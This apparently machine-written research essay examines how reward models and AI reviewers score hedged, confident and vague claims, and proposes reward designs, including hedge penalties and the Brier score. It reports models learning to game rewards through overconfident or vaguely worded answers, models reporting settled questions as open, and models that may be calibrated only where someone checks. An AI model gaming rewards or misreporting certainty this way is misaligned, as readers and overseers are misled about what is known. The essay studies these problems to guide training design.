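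Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how an open-source reward model scores expressions of certainty and doubt. They had it score replies to questions about capital cities, where each reply was a phrase such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. The reward model apparently penalized expressions of certainty relative to plain statements, and penalized hedges more.

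The human raters whose judgments were used to train the reward model also favored texts without hedges, though only slightly. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts they rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. These percentages and the reward model's scores are on different scales, so it is hard to say whether the model amplified the raters' preference or just reproduced it.

Zhou and colleagues also found that people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that began with an expression of certainty. So if a model drops its hedges to score higher with a reward model, readers will take it to be certain rather than neutral.

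Those results are from models available in 2023. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the same reward model along with four newer ones, including the top model on a public ranking. They took questions with known answers and compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". When X was wrong, all five scored the unhedged version higher, whereas an ideal reward model would score the hedged one higher. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't, the reward models' accuracy at picking the correct one fell by 22.6% on average.

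Fein and colleagues then tried a correction that requires no retraining. A reward model turns a text into a long list of internal numbers and calculates the score from them. The researchers averaged these numbers over hedged answers and over the same answers without hedges. The difference between the two averages is a direction that roughly represents hedging, and they removed the component along it before the model calculated its score.

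This reduced the bias in all five models. The reward models still scored the direct version higher on questions they could answer correctly, but they now scored the hedged version higher on questions they got wrong. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

The correction was less reliable when answers carried a label of low, medium or high confidence. At full strength, it raised the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and the correctness of its answers from 0.18 to 0.39 in one case, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Some of what looks like a bias towards confidence is evidently useful information, and removing all of it can weaken this correlation.

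This work is also difficult to apply to research conclusions. Fein and colleagues assume that a competent reward model should rank a direct correct answer above a hedged correct answer, which is reasonable for arithmetic. But a likelihood ratio of 4/3 would not justify concluding that "the model learned to recognise harm", even if H1 turned out to be true. When the evidence is undecided, the reward model should rank the hedged answer higher.

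AI reviewers show a related preference. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, used 120 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Two language models rewrote each paper to be more or less assertive in various respects, with instructions to preserve the findings. Five AI systems, in some cases the same ones that did the rewriting, then reviewed the rewritten papers under standard and strict instructions. The table gives the average change in the overall score.

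| What the rewriting changed | More assertive version | More cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the conclusions | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons | +0.29 | −0.30 |

Instructing the reviewers to be strict lowered scores by 1.36 points. The effects of caution are smaller, but training a model on these scores would still consistently reward it for claiming more.

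The pattern doesn't hold for every reviewer. When GPT-5.5 was the reviewer, cautious novelty claims lowered scores by at most 0.16 points, and in one condition not at all, while narrower conclusions once raised the score slightly. Rewriting also tended to raise low initial scores and lower high ones. Since the rewriters could change emphasis throughout a paper, some cautious versions may have lost content as well as confidence. Li and colleagues were also studying modesty rather than admissions that a question is open, so their figures are only a rough guide to how reviewers would score an honest admission of that kind.

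If training discourages hedges, models should make many errors in a confident tone, and they do. Sadi and colleagues asked five openly available models 142 factual questions, and 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Wrong answers were hedged more often than correct ones (25% against 11%), but the difference was too small to help a reader much. The wording separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

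The models also received each question with an essential detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they answered anyway, their error rate rose from 39% to 52%, but they hedged their wrong answers only about as often as before. These results don't show that rewards caused the behaviour, and the instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging.

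### Models that qualify too much

Some recent evidence points the other way. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that each would hold up under peer review. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra softened 38% of the original claims and retracted another 7.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%.

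One of the paragraphs compared summaries from the journal eLife with others. The paper's readability scores confirmed that the eLife summaries simplified more, but GPT-6-astra wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". A penalty for overclaiming would never catch this error, because the model reported a question as open when the evidence had settled it.

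AI reviewers seem to give paragraphs higher scores when they contain unsupported qualifications. Liao and colleagues had another model delete only these qualifications from the revised paragraphs, and the reviewers' overall scores fell by 0.82 on a scale from 1 to 10. Two PhD students had separately judged 60 such qualifications against the full papers. They agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. Part of the fall may reflect lost content, since scores fell more when the deletions were longer.

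AI reviewers rewarded caution here but penalized it in the study of ICLR papers. The choice of reviewers probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Claude Sonnet 5 was a reviewer in both studies. The tasks differed more. Liao and colleagues showed reviewers a single paragraph, and the soundness score depended on whether its claims matched the evidence in it. A disclaimer about the evidence addresses an objection that such a reviewer is looking for. A modest claim of novelty in a full paper doesn't address any objection, and it gives the reviewer a reason to think the paper is less important.

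GPT-6-astra usually had good reason to be cautious. The two students agreed that it had retracted the authors' claim in 18 cases, and both thought 13 of these retractions were warranted and only 1 was unnecessary. The main drawback was that four other PhD students found the heavily qualified paragraphs harder to read than ones that had only been polished. They also rated the authors' apparent certainty at 3.4 out of 5 instead of 4.4, but they answered every comprehension question correctly for both kinds of paragraph.

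When Liao and colleagues asked models only to polish the text, none added unsupported qualifications. Models did add them when asked to check the claims, and added the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. The researchers couldn't tell what in the models' training was responsible.

A developer therefore can't assume that her model starts out qualifying its claims about the right amount and that a penalty will push it into overclaiming. If it starts out like GPT-6-astra, a mild penalty on qualifications might make its papers clearer, but it would also remove some warranted qualifications unless the penalty depended on the evidence.

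### Vague assertions and explicit hedges

The experiments on training suggested that reward models that penalize hedges also tend to score vague answers above specific ones. These two tendencies are compatible because vagueness and hedging are different. A vague assertion leaves out detail about the world, while an explicit hedge shows how firmly the writer commits to a claim, which can itself be very specific.

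| | No hedge | Explicit hedge |
|---|---|---|
| **Specific claim** | "The model learned to recognise harm." | "The model may have learned to recognise harm, but cues in the wording explain the result almost as well." |
| **Vague claim** | "Context plays a role." | "Context may play a role." |

An author who is unsure about H1 can reduce her chance of being wrong by hedging the specific claim or by making it so vague that it is hard to prove wrong. A hedge draws the rater's attention to something the author doesn't know. A vague claim such as "Context plays a role" sounds like a finding, and a rater won't find an error in it. If the reward penalizes hedges and detectable errors, the vague claim avoids both penalties.

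This would explain how training could make a model both less willing to write "we can't tell" and more willing to write "the role of context". But it combines results from separate experiments, since Bharadwaj and colleagues varied the amount of detail and Fein and colleagues varied the hedge. To confirm the explanation, somebody would have to give the same reward models vague and detailed sentences about the same results, each with and without a hedge.

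### A penalty with a free allowance

A model has already been trained with a penalty for hedging, though to describe images rather than write papers. *ClaimDiff-RL* trains models to write long, detailed captions. A judge model compares each caption with a reference caption, checks every difference against the image, and gives a reward that decreases as errors become more numerous or severe.

A caption writer can avoid errors by writing "possibly a dog" or "red or orange" wherever it might be wrong. To discourage this, *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) adjusts the reward $R$ as follows:

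$$R_{\text{new}} = R \times e^{-0.1 \,\max(0,\; n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})}.$$

Here $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of phrases that match a fixed list, which includes "possibly", "seems", "roughly" and "hard to tell". The allowance $n_{\text{free}}$ is one phrase for every full 90 words. Each phrase over the allowance reduces the reward by about 10%, and five reduce it by 39%.

| Result per caption | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
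|---|---|---|
| Listed phrases per 100 words | 1.75 | 0.89 |
| Claims that the image contradicts | 1.60 | 1.52 |
| Important facts left out | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Errors beyond those in the reference caption | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The penalty halved the hedging and, encouragingly, false claims didn't become more common on the 160 images that people had described for the evaluation. The last row, which comes from a separate set of 3,000 images, suggests more errors, but the comparison gives no margin of error for any of these figures.

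The evaluation counts a claim as false only if the image contradicts it, so it can't detect the kind of overclaiming that matters here, in which a caption states as fact something the image leaves open. Suppose a distant bird could be a hawk or a crow. If training changed "possibly a hawk" to "a hawk", the count of false claims wouldn't change.

The judge's instructions suit research better than the formula does. Under them, a hedge is an error when the image clearly supports a definite claim and acceptable when the image is ambiguous. The formula then counts hedges regardless of what the image shows.

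Applied to the refusal experiment, the formula can penalize the fully explicit conclusion and miss the equivocal one. The explicit conclusion, which names both hypotheses and gives a likelihood ratio, has about 120 words and uses "may" twice. Its allowance is one, so if "may have" matches the list, it loses about 10% of its reward. The equivocal author loses nothing, because "consistent with meaningful generalization" and "underlines the role of context" match nothing on the list. A longer list might include her phrases, but a model could then learn to equivocate with others that weren't on it. *ClaimDiff-RL* acknowledges this risk for its own list.

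### Penalizing only unmarked double readings

A penalty could instead target equivocation. The author would lose points in proportion to how much the camps disagree about which future results her conclusion rules out, unless she had pointed out the double meaning herself. During training, models could predict how each camp would read the conclusion.

The following comparison takes the invented bridging scores from the model of selection and subtracts 0.6 from each text that a penalty catches.

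| Penalty falls on | Verdict for H1 | Honest text | Equivocal text | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Equivocal |
| Explicit admissions of doubt | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.75 | Equivocal |
| Anything short of a verdict | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.15 | Verdict |
| Unmarked double readings | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.15 | Honest |

A penalty on explicit doubt leaves the equivocal text first and puts the honest text further behind. A penalty on everything short of a verdict also leaves the equivocal text first until the penalty exceeds 0.55, when the verdict overtakes it. Only the penalty targeted at equivocation puts the honest text first, once it exceeds 0.25.

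With these numbers, penalizing ambiguity produces overclaiming only when the penalty is large and also applies to honest uncertainty. The bridging score helps prevent overclaiming because camp B's dislike of the verdict keeps the verdict's score low. If the reward came from camp A alone, the verdict would win with a score of 0.90 before any penalty, and a penalty on double readings would not change that.

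An author can also easily mark a double reading without reporting which explanation the result favours. An example is "by context we mean either the surrounding words or the purpose of the request". Nobody would misread this sentence. The targeted penalty would not apply to it, and the developer would need some other reason to prefer the honest text.

Models may need training even to mention that context is missing or say what they have assumed. When Sadi and colleagues removed the essential detail from their questions, only 5.7% of the answers did either. The others that attempted an answer chose a reading without saying so.

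### Scoring a stated probability

Another approach is to replace the choice between "H1", "H2" and "undecided" with a probability, and to score it in a way that rewards honesty. This has an advantage over rewarding the right hedge words, because models don't use those words consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a statement by having it answer the same question repeatedly and checking how often the new answers contradicted the statement. They then calculated the model's average confidence when it used phrases such as "I think".

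A phrase's average predicted the model's confidence fairly well on questions from the same set, but less well on questions from other sets. For GPT-5, the typical error was 0.11 within a set and 0.26 across sets. A reader who had learned how much confidence "it is likely" indicates in GPT-5's answers in one field could badly misjudge it in another.

The best-known way to score a probability is the Brier score. If an author states a probability $q$ for H1, her score is

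$$(q - o)^2,$$

where $o$ is 1 if H1 is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. If her real confidence is $p$, the score she expects is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

She can't change the last term, and the other is smallest when $q = p$, so she does best by stating exactly what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*. The example below applies the rule to an author who is 57% confident in H1.

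| Stated probability of H1 | Score if H1 is true | Score if H2 is true | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| 57% | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.245 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.297 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.429 |

The squaring is essential. If the score were simply the distance between $q$ and $o$, the same author would expect a score of 0.49 for honestly reporting 57% and 0.43 for claiming certainty, so she would do better to exaggerate.

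Under a proper rule, authors can safely admit doubt, but they still report what they believe rather than what the experiment showed. An author from camp A would honestly state 80%, and one from camp B 31%. The simulated version of the refusal experiment avoids this problem if the developers make H1 true in half of the simulated cases and tell the author so. Every author's best answer after the original result is then 57%, and readers can recover the likelihood ratio by dividing 57 by 43.

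The score detects gross overclaiming much more easily than small errors. If the right answer is 57%, fewer than 40 simulated cases would usually be enough to show that an author who always says 90% scores worse than one who says 57%, counting a difference as visible when it is twice its standard error. Telling an author who says 57% from one who says 50% would take nearly 800 cases, because their expected scores differ by only 0.005.

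### Figures that nobody can check

That last calculation shows the risk of false precision, which means giving an exact figure or verdict that the evidence can't support. The ratio of 4/3 for the refusal experiment rests on two judgments. If knowledgeable people would accept anything from 0.7 to 0.9 for the result's probability under H1 and from 0.5 to 0.7 under H2, the ratio could be between 1 and 1.8. An author who reports it as 1.33 wrongly implies that she can tell it from 1.4.

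A penalty for ambiguity could encourage overclaiming. "Nearly tied" looks vaguer than "1.37", so a model might learn to replace the phrase with the number. The number would be invented, but a reader might find it more scientific than the honest phrase. A better conclusion would be "about 4/3, or between 1 and 1.8 under other reasonable assumptions". This is less exact than "1.37", but both camps would understand it the same way, so it isn't ambiguous and the penalty shouldn't apply to it.

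Developers can catch some invented figures by asking the model for the ratio several times without showing it its earlier answers. If the answers are 0.7, 1.4 and 2.5, the decimals are meaningless, and the answers are inconsistent even about which hypothesis the result favours. Consistent answers would be less informative, because a model can repeat the same made-up number. Changing the results shown to the model, as in the panel test, would expose such repetition.

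A more basic limitation of scoring rules is that they need a known answer to score against. Researchers may never establish, for example, whether the refusing model learned to recognise harm. How the developers treat such cases affects what the writing model learns from cases where the answer is known.

Suppose only half of all questions are ever resolved. If a verdict on an unresolved question scores 0 and "undecided" always scores 0.7, an author who is certain of H1 can expect only 0.5 for saying so. She would score better by writing "undecided" every time, which is the mistake GPT-6-astra made with the eLife summaries. If the developers instead leave unresolved questions out of training, they avoid that distortion but give the model no direct reason to be careful on them. A model that could recognise such questions might learn to be calibrated only where somebody was going to check. Asking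 a panel to supply the missing answers would make the score depend on approval again, which caused the original problem.

When a test could separate the hypotheses, the developers can do better by scoring predictions of its result instead of waiting for a verdict on the hypotheses. Where no such test exists, as with Newton's two universes, no future result can expose an overclaim. But an author who writes "no observation could separate these hypotheses" has made a definite claim, which either camp can refute by naming such an observation. The developers could reward the camps for trying, and reward the author for "undecided" only if both fail.
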